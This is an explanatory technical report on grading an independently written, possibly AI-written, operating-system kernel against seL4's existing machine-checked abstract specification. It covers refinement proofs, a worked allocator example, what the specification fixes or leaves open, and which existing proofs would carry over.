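# Reusing an existing verified kernel specification to grade an independently written kernel

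## What does it mean to grade a kernel against an existing specification?

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, where it has unlimited access to the hardware. It divides memory and processor time among programs, passes messages between them and keeps each one away from the others' data. No other software can contain its mistakes, so one bug can damage anything on the machine. A microkernel leaves out whatever an ordinary program could do instead, so device drivers, file systems and networking run outside it, without privileges. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the typical microkernel at tens of thousands of lines of code, about a thousandth the size of a conventional kernel.

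That small size makes formal verification practical. The developers write a mathematical description of what the kernel must do (its specification) and then prove that the code does it for every possible input. These proofs can run to hundreds of thousands of lines, far more than a human referee could check, so they are written in a proof assistant, a program that takes definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language and checks every inference. A proof that passes is called machine-checked. It is as trustworthy as the checker, and proof assistants keep the critical part of the checker small. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) explains that the soundness of Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant used for seL4, depends only on a relatively small core of code. Isabelle can also export a proof so that a separate, simpler program can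 check it again.

seL4 is a microkernel from a research group in Sydney, and the first general-purpose kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, presented that proof for what were then 8,700 lines of C. The last gap had closed on 29 July 2009, a date that the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* still marks each year: the team removed the final "sorry", Isabelle's placeholder for a theorem that its author has assumed and not yet proved. Programs on seL4 get nearly everything through capabilities, unforgeable tokens that the kernel stores and that each give the right to use one object. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists proved versions for Arm, RISC-V and x86 processors. All of them run on a single processor core.

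CertiKOS, from Yale University, is a framework for building verified kernels as a stack of thin layers, with proofs written in the Coq proof assistant (since renamed Rocq). *Deep Specifications and Certified Abstraction Layers* (Gu, Koenig and colleagues, 2015) describes a kernel built from 37 such layers. A later CertiKOS kernel, mC2, has 6,500 lines of C and x86 assembly and runs on several cores at once. *Building Certified Concurrent OS Kernels* (Gu, Shao and colleagues, 2019) reports that specifying mC2's system calls takes only 450 lines of Coq.

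Both projects wrote the specification and the code together. The question here is whether the specification could stay unchanged while someone else, perhaps an AI system, writes a different kernel, and whether a proof could then settle if that kernel is correct.

### seL4's three layers

The seL4 proof connects three descriptions of the same kernel. The highest-level one, the abstract specification, defines the effect of each system call, interrupt and memory fault, but not how the kernel produces it. It is exact about anything a program can observe, including the binary encoding of arguments and the reporting of errors, but it represents data as mathematical sets, lists, trees and functions.

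The executable specification is the layer below. The team first wrote a working prototype of the kernel in the programming language Haskell, and a tool translated it into Isabelle. This layer defines the data structures and algorithms that the C code follows. For example, the capability derivation tree records which capability came from which, so that the kernel can revoke access and reuse memory safely. The abstract specification represents it as a tree, while the executable specification uses a doubly linked list with level information, whose pointers the kernel updates one by one. Similarly, the abstract scheduler picks any runnable thread, while the executable one searches through priority queues in a particular way.

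The C code is the lowest of the three. Programmers wrote it by hand from the prototype, and the Isabelle proof uses a formal model of what the C means. When Cock, Klein and Sewell described the upper half of the proof in *Secure Microkernels, State Monads and Scalable Refinement*, the abstract specification had about 3,000 lines, the executable one 7,500 and the C code about 10,000.

M_A is the machine defined by the abstract specification, M_E is the one defined by the executable specification, and M_C is the one defined by the C program. The proof shows that M_E refines M_A and that M_C refines M_E. Refinement is transitive, so M_C refines M_A, and the final statement doesn't mention M_E. In some configurations, a separate set of tools extends the chain from the C code to the compiled binary.

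The chain of proofs does not cover everything. Klein and colleagues assumed the correctness of the hardware, the hand-written assembly code, cache management and about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. These unverified parts can contain faults. In 2026 the seL4 Foundation released version 17.0.0 after an audit of code outside the proofs' scope and fixes to unverified configurations. Some of the reports came from the AI company Anthropic.

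### Refinement and forward simulation

Refinement compares the possible behaviors of two machines, as seen by an observer. For a kernel, the observer is any program running on it, and the user-visible state consists of registers and the memory that programs can access. Everything else, such as queues, lists and capability records, is internal, and an implementation may represent it in any way.

Cock and colleagues describe each machine by three functions. Init sets up the machine's state from a given external state, Step gives the states it may reach after an event such as a system call, and Fin extracts the part that is visible from outside. Running machine M from external state x through a list of events es yields a set of possible visible outcomes, exec(M, x, es). A concrete machine C refines an abstract machine A when, for every x and every es,

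exec(C, x, es) ⊆ exec(A, x, es).

The outcomes form a set because a specification may be nondeterministic, allowing several results from which the implementation may choose. Refinement therefore runs in one direction only. The implementation must produce only allowed results, but it need not be able to produce all of them.

Nobody can examine every list of events one by one, so forward simulation reduces the problem to single steps. The prover picks a state relation R, where R(σ, s) means that the concrete state s validly represents the abstract state σ, and proves three conditions.

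- **Start.** For every initial concrete state s₀ there is an initial abstract state σ₀ with R(σ₀, s₀).
- **Step.** If R(σ, s) holds and C can go from s to s′ on event e, then A can go from σ to some σ′ on the same event, with R(σ′, s′).
- **View.** If R(σ, s) holds, then Fin(σ) = Fin(s).

In symbols, the step condition is

R(σ, s) ∧ s –e→ s′ ⟹ ∃σ′. σ –e→ σ′ ∧ R(σ′, s′).

For every step the implementation can take, the specification has a permitted move that keeps the two in correspondence. Since the two machines start in correspondence, they remain so after any number of steps, and the view condition then implies that their visible outcomes are equal.

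The state relation R belongs to the proof and does not appear in the statement of refinement, so whoever writes a new kernel can choose R without anyone having to approve it for grading. Trying to cheat with a trivial R does not work. If R links every abstract state to every concrete one, the step condition is easy to meet, but the view condition fails because R links states that look different from outside. An empty R fails at the start because it does not link the initial states.

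The step condition would often be false if it had to hold for every conceivable state, including corrupted ones the kernel never reaches. Provers therefore first establish invariants, which are properties that hold at the beginning and that every operation preserves, and then assume them when they check a step. A typical invariant is that every back link in a list points to the right element.

Inclusion also holds for a program that hangs on every call, because such a program produces no outcomes and the empty set is a subset of every set. Klein and colleagues ruled this out for seL4 by also proving that, given their assumptions, every system call terminates and the kernel never crashes or runs into undefined behaviour. A grading theorem would need to include the same guarantees.

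### A worked example: handing out identifiers

Suppose a small kernel service hands out the identifiers 0, 1, 2 and 3. Its abstract state is the set F of free identifiers, initially {0, 1, 2, 3}. The call *allocate* removes and returns any member of F, or returns an error if F is empty. The call *release(x)* puts x back into F, and does nothing if x is already there. The result of each call goes into a register that the calling program can read, so the result is user-visible, while F is internal.

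One programmer implements this with a linked free list. A variable *head* holds an identifier, and each entry holds the next identifier or an end marker. *Allocate* takes the identifier at the head. *Release* searches the list for x and, if it is absent, puts it at the front. Another programmer uses a four-bit bitmap, b₀ to b₃, where 1 means free. *Allocate* scans upwards from b₀, clears the first 1 and returns its position. *Release(x)* sets bₓ to 1.

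Their state relations differ accordingly:

- R_list holds between F and a list when the list ends, contains no identifier twice, and contains exactly the members of F.
- R_bit holds between F and the bits when, for each i, bᵢ = 1 if and only if i ∈ F.

Both relations also require the result register to match on the two sides, which satisfies the view condition. Here is how the three states change over five calls.

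| | Specification (F) | Free list | Bitmap (b₃b₂b₁b₀) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | {0, 1, 2, 3} | 0 → 1 → 2 → 3 | 1111 |
| After three allocations (0, 1, 2) | {3} | 3 | 1000 |
| After *release(0)*, then *release(1)* | {0, 1, 3} | 1 → 0 → 3 | 1011 |

Now a program calls *allocate* again. The free list returns 1 and becomes 0 → 3. The specification allows 0, 1 or 3, so we pick 1 there too, which leaves F = {0, 3}. The list contains exactly 0 and 3, so R_list still holds. The bitmap instead returns 0 and becomes 1010. We pick 0 in the specification, which leaves F = {1, 3}. Bits 1 and 3 are set, so R_bit still holds.

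In general, if the list is x₁ → x₂ → … → xₙ, the list implementation returns x₁. By R_list, x₁ is in F, so the specification can also return x₁, which leaves F without x₁. No identifier occurs twice, so the rest of the list contains exactly that set. In the bitmap, the scan finds a 1 bit at some position i, so i is in F, and clearing that bit removes only i. When F is empty, both implementations return the error. *Release* adds x to the set in the specification and in both implementations, and the starting states match. Both implementations therefore pass, although after the same six calls one program holds identifier 1 and the other holds identifier 0.

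If we change one word of the specification, so that *allocate* must return the *lowest* free identifier, the bitmap still passes because it scans from the bottom, but the free list fails. On the sixth call, F is {0, 1, 3}, so the only allowed result is 0, but the list returns 1. No other state relation can fix this, because the wrong result is observable and the inclusion itself is false. Tests could easily miss the fault, because the list returns 0, 1, 2, 3 in order as long as a program only allocates. The programmer could repair the list by making *release* insert each identifier in its sorted place, and would then need a stricter state relation that also requires ascending order.

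A loose specification therefore admits more designs, while programs can rely on more under a strict one. seL4's abstract specification is loose in several places, including the choice of the next thread. CertiKOS uses deterministic specifications because Gu and colleagues want any two implementations of an interface to be indistinguishable to the programs above it. They would accept "lowest free" but not "any free", because the list and the bitmap give visibly different answers under the looser wording.

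### The grading proposal

The grader fixes the abstract specification, the hardware model, the formal meaning of the programming language and the theorem, which states that the candidate refines M_A and always finishes its calls. The candidate's author supplies the kernel, a state relation, whatever invariants the design needs and a proof, which the proof checker accepts or rejects. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* calls such a checker a *proof oracle*. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) calls the AI system's side of the work *vericoding*, meaning writing new code that provably meets a given specification.

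The original work on seL4 provides a basis for this idea. Klein and colleagues write of the kernel's abstract specification that "all implementations that refine this specification will be binary compatible", meaning that compiled programs would run unchanged on any of them. The claim covers implementations other than the project's own, although the project needed only one.

The closest thing in operation today is *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for smaller programs, made up of 43 multi-module software repositories in the proof assistant Lean. The data types, function signatures and specifications are fixed, and each specification is a condition on *any* implementation with the right signatures. For example, one specification for a ledger of accounts requires a newly created account to have a balance of zero, whatever code creates it. In the benchmark's main mode, an AI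 agent writes both the code and the proofs, and an independent grader transfers only those parts into a fresh copy of the repository before checking them. The best agent fully solved 27 of the 43 repositories. A kernel would be harder, both because it is larger and because its specification describes one whole machine rather than separate properties of functions. The candidate's behaviour has to stay consistent with that specification through every possible sequence of calls, interrupts and faults.

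Grading against a specification is attractive for AI-written code because the verdict does not depend on anyone reading the code. AI systems can already produce operating systems faster than people can review them. *OSFoundry* (2026), for example, describes agents that generated a complete, bootable one. That system passes its functional tests but has no machine-checked proof, and the free list above shows that passing tests may be weak evidence of correctness. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proof suits language models particularly well, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. People would then have no more reason to inspect the code than they now have to inspect a compiler's output.

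Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move to the specification, since someone still has to check that the proved properties are the ones wanted. Reusing an existing kernel specification removes much of that work, because it is already written and has had years of scrutiny. The seL4 team has also proved security properties of its abstract specification, including that a program cannot change data without authority. If an AI system wrote both the specification and the kernel, a mistake in the specification could let a mistake in the kernel go unnoticed. This cannot happen if the specification predates the kernel and the kernel's author cannot edit it.

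The verdict still covers only what the theorem states. The seL4 team warned in Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". A candidate could pass and still be uselessly slow, because the abstract specification doesn't cover execution time. It could also fail because the specification requires some behavior of the original kernel that no program relies on.

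How often that would happen depends on what the specification demands of every implementation and what the existing proofs assume about one. In the identifier example, the specification demands that each result was free at the time of the call. The proof for the free list also needs the list to have no loops or repeats, an assumption that has no meaning for the bitmap. seL4 has the same mixture on a far larger scale, with more than 150 invariants across its layers. The split between demands and assumptions does not match the split between the abstract specification and the layers below it. Many of the invariants concern the abstract specification alone, so they would hold for any candidate that refines it. But Klein and colleagues acknowledge that some of the C code's size restrictions are visible in the abstract specification, where they would bind a kernel that does not need them.

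## What does seL4's abstract specification demand of any implementation?

Klein and colleagues promise binary compatibility for every kernel that refines the abstract specification, and they had an early demonstration of it during development. They connected the Haskell prototype to a hardware simulator, which ran ordinary compiled programs and passed each system call to the prototype. They ran part of Iguana, an embedded operating system, this way. The prototype and the C kernel are therefore two implementations with the same binary interface. But the C code follows the prototype's design, so comparing them shows little about how much freedom an independent implementer would have.

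That freedom depends on how much of the specification's content programs can observe, since a new state relation can absorb most of the rest.

### What the specification fixes

seL4 has only six system calls. One gives up the processor, and the other five need a capability. Most of the interface lies in what those five do with different capabilities. If the capability refers to a communication channel, the call passes a message to another program. If it refers to a kernel object, such as a thread or a page table, the call asks the kernel to do something to that object. The real interface is the sum of the operations on all object types, and a candidate has to support every one of them.

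It also has to read and write arguments in exactly the same binary format. General Dynamics C4 Systems' *Basic Data Structures* (2014), a source file of the specification with sizes for 32-bit processors, defines the word that describes each message. The lowest seven bits give the number of data words, the next two give the number of capabilities sent along, and three more tell the receiver how those capabilities arrived. The remaining bits hold a label that the sender chooses. A sender that wants label 5, one extra capability and three words of data therefore writes

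5 × 2¹² + 1 × 2⁷ + 3 = 20,611.

The kernel treats any length above 120 as 120. A kernel that used a different layout would fail, even though that layout might be just as sensible, because existing programs have seL4's layout compiled into them.

The specification is equally exact about errors. If a call has two faults, the order of the specification's checks determines which error the program receives, and a candidate must return the same one. Most seL4 calls also finish all their checks before they change anything, so one that fails leaves the kernel's state unchanged. A candidate could start making changes before the checks finish and undo them on failure, as long as no program can tell the difference.

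Some of the exact values in the specification come from the C code. A badge is a number that the owner of a channel attaches to a capability so that the receiver can tell senders apart. It occupies a 32-bit word, but the specification keeps only 28 bits, "for implementation reasons" according to a comment in the file. If a program asks for the badge F0000001 (in hexadecimal), receivers see 00000001. A candidate kernel with room for all 32 bits would still have to discard the top four.

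A candidate kernel must also match the specification's object sizes. In seL4, a program that wants a new thread gives the kernel a region of free memory, called untyped memory, and the kernel builds the thread's record there, rather than in a private pool as many kernels do. Programs therefore have to know how much memory each object takes. In the 2014 file, a thread control block (the kernel's record of one thread) takes 2⁹ = 512 bytes, an endpoint (a channel for messages) takes 2⁴ = 16 bytes, and a table of capabilities takes 16 bytes per slot. A fresh region of 4,096 bytes holds exactly eight thread control blocks, so the kernel must grant the eighth request for a thread and refuse the ninth.

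A candidate kernel whose thread record needs only 300 bytes must still allot 512 bytes to it. If the record needs 600 bytes, the kernel would have to keep the other 88 elsewhere, for example in memory it set aside at start-up.

The specification also fixes where new objects go. The capability for an untyped region contains a free index, which marks where the unused part begins. A candidate could place its own records in a different order without programs noticing, since they cannot read those records. But it has to put frames, the pieces of memory that programs use, where the specification puts them, because the user-visible state includes the contents of that memory at each physical address.

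Each endpoint in the specification keeps its waiting threads in an ordered list. A program can observe whose message arrives first, so a candidate kernel must serve the threads in the order the specification gives.

### What the specification leaves open

The scheduler is the clearest case of deliberate looseness. Klein and colleagues define it in a few lines, which amount to

next thread ∈ {all runnable threads} ∪ {idle thread},

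where the idle thread is the one that runs when nothing else has work to do. seL4's own priority queues, in which threads of equal priority take turns, are one way to satisfy this rule. A candidate could instead use a lottery, a fixed timetable or a single queue. Even a kernel that always idles would comply.

This rule limits what binary compatibility guarantees. The thread record in the 2014 file has no priority field, because priorities belong to a separate, optional part of the specification. A program can still make the call that sets a priority, but in the loose version of the specification that call has no effect on which thread runs next. A device driver that relies on interrupting background work would run on a compliant kernel but might miss all its deadlines.

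The capability derivation tree leaves a different kind of freedom, the choice of data structure. The specification stores the tree as a map from each capability's slot to its parent's slot. If a program derives capability B from A and then C from B, the map contains B ↦ A and C ↦ B, and revoking A deletes both B and C. Programs can see which capabilities survive a revocation but not the data structure the kernel used, so a candidate could replace the executable specification's linked list with parent pointers, arrays of children or a separate table. It could not then reuse the proofs about the list.

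Matichuk and Murray, in *Extensible Specifications for Automatic Re-Use of Specifications and Proofs*, count only three main places where the specification uses nondeterminism to hide implementation details. These are the scheduler, the order in which a revocation deletes capabilities, and the order in which the kernel hands out hardware address-space identifiers, which the processor uses to tag cached address translations so that it need not discard them at every switch between programs. Together the three places affected about 2% of the specification's text. In the rest, a candidate kernel can choose how it represents its state and computes its results, but it has almost no freedom in what those results are.

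The specification also leaves out some things that matter in practice. Its machine model has functions for operations such as cleaning a cache or masking an interrupt, and the seL4 team deliberately assumed as little as possible about most of them. They relied on ordinary testing where correctness depends on cache and address-translation flushes. A candidate that omitted a necessary flush could therefore pass the proof and fail on real hardware.

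The abstract specification also leaves a gap at start-up. L4.verified, the project that maintains seL4's specifications and proofs, warns that the specification's initial state is a dummy that only demonstrates that some state satisfies the invariants. A formal description of real initialization exists outside the main specification, but that project is paused. A grader would have to add its own requirements for the memory and capabilities that the first program receives. Otherwise, a candidate kernel could start by keeping nearly everything for itself.

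### Traces of the original kernel

Parts of the abstract state look like a description of one particular kernel. These parts bind a candidate to different degrees.

**Addresses.** The specification's heap is a partial function from addresses to kernel objects, and each capability contains the address of its object. A candidate doesn't have to store the kernel's own records at the same addresses, because programs refer to a capability by its position in a table and never see the address inside it. For example, a candidate could keep all its threads in a central array, and its state relation could translate between array positions and abstract addresses.

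Daum, Billing and Klein explain in *Concerned with the Unprivileged* that heap addresses agree across all three layers of the existing proof, but this agreement is a feature of seL4's own state relation. The same relation already handles a larger difference between layers, since a page table is one object in the abstract specification and 256 separate heap entries in the layers below.

**Zombies and preemption points.** Deleting a large table of capabilities can take a long time, and seL4 must not ignore interrupts during the deletion. It checks for them at chosen places called preemption points. If an interrupt is pending, seL4 saves its progress, handles the interrupt and later restarts the call. It may save the progress in the object itself or in the last capability that refers to it. A capability that stores this progress is called a zombie. It gives its holder no authority, but it occupies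 its slot until the deletion ends.

Programs can observe a paused deletion. Another program may run during the pause, try to fill the slot and fail. It may also try to delete the same object, in which case it continues the deletion from where the first program stopped. The first program may then find that its capability has become invalid. A candidate could record progress in a list of pending deletions, and a state relation could reconstruct the zombies from that list. But the candidate would have to stop only in states that correspond to ones the specification can reach. If it stopped halfway through some other operation, and programs could see the result, no state relation could match its behavior to the specification.

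A simpler candidate might never pause. The nondeterministic specification apparently allows this, because its test on the kernel's record of completed work can have either result. Such an implementation would produce no zombies that other programs could see, but interrupts would have long waits, which the abstract specification does not limit.

Preemption is also why the order of deletion matters. When a revocation stops partway, programs can detect which derived capabilities were deleted first, whereas an uninterrupted revocation would delete them all before any program could check.

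seL4 programs directly handle address-space identifiers (ASIDs), which are separate from the hardware's identifiers. To build an address space, a program works with page tables, frames and ASID pools, the objects that supply these identifiers. Klein and colleagues call the identifiers a user-visible artefact of the current implementation, "not fundamental in any way", and in 2014 they expected to remove them. A later version of the specification still contains rules for choosing a free one. A state relation cannot make up for their absence, because existing programs make calls on ASID pools, so a candidate kernel would have to provide the identifiers even if it had no use for them.

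The proofs partly shaped the specification. The team wrote it alongside the prototype, and work on each informed the other. Some revisions exposed limits of the implementation, as with badges, and these limits restrict every later candidate. Others made proofs easier and place little burden on a candidate. For example, the C code keeps the capabilities for delivering interrupts in a single array, while the abstract specification gives each interrupt a separate object. According to a comment in *Basic Data Structures*, the objects are separate because the security proof would not work with one object that everyone can access. The state relation connects the two arrangements.

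Daum and colleagues made similar changes. The abstract specification originally used the same type for memory permissions and capability rights, so {Read} and {Read, Grant} were two ways of writing the same memory permission. They changed the specification to use one form consistently. This would not affect any program, but it made it possible to compute the abstract permission from the concrete one, which a stronger version of the refinement theorem required.

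### How much of the state counts as observable

That stronger theorem changes which differences between the specification's state and the implementation's state a grader's state relation can allow. In the original seL4 proof, Fin extracted little beyond the user-visible state. Daum and colleagues extended it to return the whole abstract state, including all kernel objects and capabilities. This required functions that compute the abstract state from the executable one, and the executable state from the C one.

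Suppose the specification of the identifier service from the worked example also records which identifier a program released last, but no call ever uses this record and the bitmap does not store it. The bitmap still passes under the original theorem, because that theorem's state relation can link one bitmap to every abstract state with the same free set F, whatever the record contains. It fails under the stronger theorem, because one bitmap now corresponds to several abstract states and no function can determine from the bitmap which of them is right. To pass, the programmer would have to store a variable that no call uses.

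The seL4 team had this problem with their own kernel. The abstract specification kept some information about deleted objects that the lower layers did not have, so the team changed the specification to erase that information along with the object. A candidate kernel's author could not do the same, because the specification has to stay fixed during grading.

The stronger theorem transfers more of the existing results to the candidate's code. A property proved about the abstract specification transfers only if it can be expressed in terms of the observable state, and many security properties concern capabilities and page tables. The original theorem admits more designs, so a grader has to balance the two. One compromise would be to expose who holds which capability and leave the rest internal.

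At the other extreme, Daum and colleagues note that refinement would become meaningless if the observable state could take only a single value, because every kernel would look the same from outside. So the grader must define Fin for the parts that programs can see, however much freedom it gives the candidate elsewhere.

### One core, one step at a time

The abstract specification describes everything from entering the kernel to leaving it as a single step, which appears to programs to happen at once. Its top-level function, *call_kernel*, takes an event, handles it, chooses the next thread and then prepares that thread to run.

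This function runs inside a small automaton that is always in user mode, kernel mode or idle mode. In user mode, the running program may change its registers and the memory available to it in any way, so the model covers careless and malicious programs as well as correct ones. A system call, fault or interrupt moves the machine into kernel mode, where *call_kernel* runs once and then passes control to a thread or to the idle loop. An interrupt can also end idle mode. A candidate kernel has to fit into the same automaton, because every layer of the proof uses the same models of the machine and of user programs.

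The abstract specification excludes multicore kernels because its state contains only one current thread and one set of live registers, so it cannot represent two programs running at the same moment. Even a correct multicore candidate would have no abstract behaviour to match. When Klein and colleagues published their account, an experimental multicore version of seL4 existed, with a separate formal argument that extended large parts of the proof to it. A grader would need similar additional theory to reuse the single-core specification for a multicore kernel.

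The specification does not forbid a single-core kernel that accepts interrupts at any point, because refinement compares externally visible behaviour. But the candidate's author would have to prove that every possible interleaving has the same effect as some sequence of whole steps. The seL4 designers avoided this proof by keeping interrupts off most of the time and using a single kernel stack.

The model also fits poorly with how programmers think about system calls. Suppose thread Y calls *receive* before any message is available. The kernel blocks Y and runs something else. Later, thread X calls *send*, and the kernel copies the message into Y's registers or memory during X's call. To a programmer writing Y, this is one call that took a while and returned a message, but in the specification it is two steps, possibly with thousands of unrelated steps between them, and the step that completes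 Y's call is part of X's.

Sewell (2025), in *Splitting the seL4 Specification*, proposes to divide each kernel step into smaller ones that belong to particular threads. A *receive* that finds a waiting sender would become six steps:

1. Check Y's arguments and find the endpoint.
2. Remove X from the endpoint's queue.
3. Fetch the message from X.
4. Deliver it to Y.
5. Clean up X's reply capabilities if necessary.
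6. Update Y's scheduling state if necessary.

Some kernel entries would have more than ten. The split should let people verify programs X and Y separately against the resulting model. It should also simplify the integrity property, which currently needs an exception to let X write a message into Y.

The important condition for a candidate kernel is that the small steps, chained together, yield the original specification. Sewell wants this so that the existing refinement proof still holds, and a candidate's proof would still hold for the same reason. In September 2025 that result was "proven and then broken again", the proof that intermediate states satisfy the invariants was mostly done, and work on the new integrity property remained. A grader that adopts the split version should still compare states only at entry and exit, because the order of the small steps partly follows the existing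 specification and a kernel might have good reasons to use a different order. For example, Sewell has already proved that the kernel can transfer the message and mark the thread as running in either order, because the two operations use separate parts of the state.

Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, points out that nobody has yet proved that the abstract specification satisfies what the reference manual's English descriptions imply. A programmer who reads the manual expects a statement of the form "if P holds before *receive*, then Q holds when it returns". For a blocking call, a proof of that statement has to cover the first step, the step that unblocks the caller, and any finite sequence of irrelevant steps between them.

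Sison found no earlier kernel verification that had done this for calls that wait on another process. By 2026 the proofs were almost complete for a few motivating cases. Until the proofs cover the whole interface, a candidate kernel that passes has been shown to match only seL4's formal description, and it will repeat any difference between that description and the manual.

### Choosing among the specifications

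The seL4 project has several formal specifications of the same kernel, and a grader could use any of them as its fixed target.

| Specification | What its state contains | Choices left to the implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Executable | Linked derivation list, priority queues, size limits on capabilities | None, apart from the behaviour of the hardware |
| Deterministic abstract | Derivation tree with ordered children, priority queues, scheduling domains | Almost none |
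| Nondeterministic abstract | Derivation tree, kernel objects, memory contents; no priorities | Next thread, order of revocation, hardware identifiers |
| capDL | Capabilities and the access they give; no memory contents | Far more than in the other three |

The executable specification does not quite force a candidate to use seL4's own data structures. If only registers and user memory are observable, a state relation can here too map the linked list to whatever structure the candidate uses instead. seL4 itself contains an example in its optional fast path for messages, which is hand-tuned C code that changes the kernel's state in a different order from the general code. The team proved that it still refines the executable specification.

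Another reason the executable specification is too tight is that it leaves no choice between visible results, so a candidate kernel must copy every scheduling decision. The candidate's developer would also have to relate the new kernel to thousands of lines of bookkeeping that describe seL4's design.

The deterministic abstract specification exists because of the proof of confidentiality, the property that a program cannot learn data it has no right to read. Refinement does not preserve this property when the specification leaves choices open. Suppose threads A and B are both runnable, and another program holds a secret bit. A kernel could run A next if the bit is 0 and B if it is 1. A specification that lets the scheduler pick any runnable thread allows both choices, so this kernel refines it, but anyone who can see which thread ran first learns the secret.

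Integrity does not have this problem because it restricts individual steps. If no allowed step changes data without authority, a kernel that takes only allowed steps cannot do so either. Confidentiality compares two runs that differ only in the secret and requires them to look the same to an outsider. The specification may allow each run even though the difference between them reveals the secret. The team therefore needed a specification that settles each choice by a stated rule, so they could prove that the rule does not depend on secrets.

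General Dynamics C4 Systems' *Abstract Specification Instantiations* (2014), another source file, contains those rules. Each thread belongs to a domain, and the kernel gives the domains fixed turns from a repeating list. Each domain has a queue for every priority level, and the scheduler looks for the highest-priority queue that is not empty. A revocation deletes the first child in an ordered list. The kernel takes the first free address-space identifier when it needs one. A counter of completed work, with a limit of 100 units, determines when a long operation may pause.

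A candidate kernel would always have to make the same decisions that these queues and lists produce, but it would not have to store them. Some of the rules simply reproduce the original kernel. According to the file's comments, the function that walks the derivation tree replicates a function in the Haskell prototype, and the order of the children reflects how the implementation stores them. A kernel that revoked capabilities in a different order would fail, even though it would be no less secure.

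Both abstract versions come from a single text, using a method Matichuk and Murray call extensible specifications. They explain it with an allocator much like the identifier service. At each point of choice, the text defines a set of permitted results, such as the free identifiers F, and leaves a place for an optional rule for choosing among them. With no rule, the kernel may return any member of F. With the rule "take the head of the list", it must return the first identifier in the list. A guard prevents any rule from producing a result outside the permitted set, so everything proved about the general text holds for every version.

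The method saved work because a separate deterministic specification would have duplicated about 98% of the original, which then had around 5,500 lines. Matichuk and Murray instead changed about 2% of the original and about 1,000 of the 65,000 lines of proof that depended on it. By then they had covered revocation and hardware identifiers and were still designing a scheduler that would preserve confidentiality.

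This suggests that the grader could accommodate a candidate with its own scheduler by writing a third rule for it, while keeping the general text fixed and retaining the results that hold for all versions. In practice the file supports only two sensible versions, so someone would have to extend it and prove confidentiality for the new scheduler.

capDL, short for capability distribution language, errs in the other direction. It describes which program holds which capability, and L4.verified uses it mainly to reason about how a system reaches its intended initial configuration. The model leaves out memory contents as far as possible, so a kernel that garbled every message could still satisfy it. The project has proved, in L4.verified's *CapDL Refinement Proof*, that the abstract specification refines capDL. A candidate that passes against the abstract specification therefore meets the capDL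 description too, and grading against capDL alone would give up most of the value.

A first trial could use a smaller specification. L4.verified's *Static Separation Kernel API* describes one that removes every system call except notifications, which are simple signals between programs. The project has also proved that a suitably configured seL4 is equivalent to it. A kernel written to this specification would not need dynamic object creation or revocation, which account for much of the difficulty above, but it would be far less useful.

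For a full kernel, the nondeterministic abstract specification is the best starting point. It fixes what programs need to run and leaves open the choices that competent designers might make differently. Its scheduler is too permissive to be the only requirement on which thread runs when, so the grader would need to add another scheduling requirement. If the grade must cover confidentiality, the deterministic version is the only one of the four with a finished proof to build on, and the candidate then has to follow seL4's scheduling decisions exactly.

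### The target changes with architecture and release

L4.verified maintains versions of the nondeterministic abstract specification for five architectures: 32-bit Arm with and without support for virtual machines, 64-bit Arm, 64-bit x86 and 64-bit RISC-V. The versions share most of their text but differ in page tables, object sizes and the capabilities for hardware features. The 32-bit Arm version without virtual machines has the most complete set of proofs, and the others generally have only some of them. A grader who wants the largest body of existing results would choose that version, even if the candidate kernel is meant for newer hardware.

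The interface also changes between releases. Version 14.0.0, released in November 2025, is a breaking change according to its release notes (seL4, 2025). It added a call for setting flags on a thread and, on some Arm systems, a type of capability for signalling other processor cores. It tightened a scheduling call's argument checks, which had been more lenient than the manual. It also corrected the size of the thread object on 32-bit RISC-V systems with floating-point hardware. A candidate that copied version 13's argument checks would accept arguments that version 14 rejects, so it could not satisfy a specification of the newer behaviour.

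Version 15.0.0, released four months later, was also a breaking release. According to the notes from seL4 (2026), programs now set the domain schedule at run time, whereas developers previously compiled it into the kernel. In the mixed-criticality configuration, which manages processor time differently, the unit for a domain's turn changed from microseconds to timer ticks, so the same number in the same register now means a different length of time.

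The specification's internal structure changes too. On 1 May 2025 the L4.verified maintainers moved the scheduler's state out of an optional extension, changing the files for scheduling and basic data structures. The rule "any runnable thread, or idle" comes from the older structure. A grader who wants to allow that freedom has to name a version that contains the rule, along with the architecture and configuration, before the candidate kernel's author begins work.

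## Which seL4 proofs would have to be redone for a new implementation?

seL4's proofs lie on either side of the abstract specification. Those above it show that the specification has desirable properties, for example that no program can change data without authority. Those below it show that seL4's own design and code follow the specification. A candidate kernel with its own proof of refinement inherits nearly everything above the specification. How much it can reuse from below depends on how closely it resembles seL4.

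Three hypothetical kernels cover most of the range of new implementations. The *same-design* kernel is new C code that keeps the data structures and algorithms of the executable specification. The *new-design* kernel is also in C but has its own data structures. The *Rust* kernel also has its own data structures and is written in a language that seL4's tools cannot read.

L4.verified keeps each proof in its own directory, and the table below lists them with sizes from older publications. *Mind the Gap*, by Winwood, Klein and colleagues, counted the lines of the two refinement proofs when the second covered 91% of the C functions, and Klein and colleagues reported the other figures in 2014. seL4's *Fact Sheet* now gives a total of 1.3 million lines of proof, compared with 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications in 2014, so the table is a better guide to the proofs' relative sizes than to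 their current sizes.

| Proof (directory) | Reported size or effort | Same-design C | New-design C | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariants of the abstract specification (*invariant-abstract*) | Part of the 117,000 lines below | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Abstract to executable specification (*refine*) | 117,000 lines, with invariants | Kept | Partly kept | Partly kept |
| Executable specification to C (*crefine*) | 50,000 lines | Partly kept | Redone | Redone, with new tools |
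| Integrity (*access-control*) | 10,500 lines | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Confidentiality (*infoflow*) | 20.4 person-months | Kept | Kept if the kernel refines the deterministic specification | Same condition |
| capDL refinement (*drefine*) | 17.2 person-months | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Binary verification (*asmrefine*) | 2 person-years | Redone by the existing tool | Redone by the existing tool | Redone, after adapting the tool |

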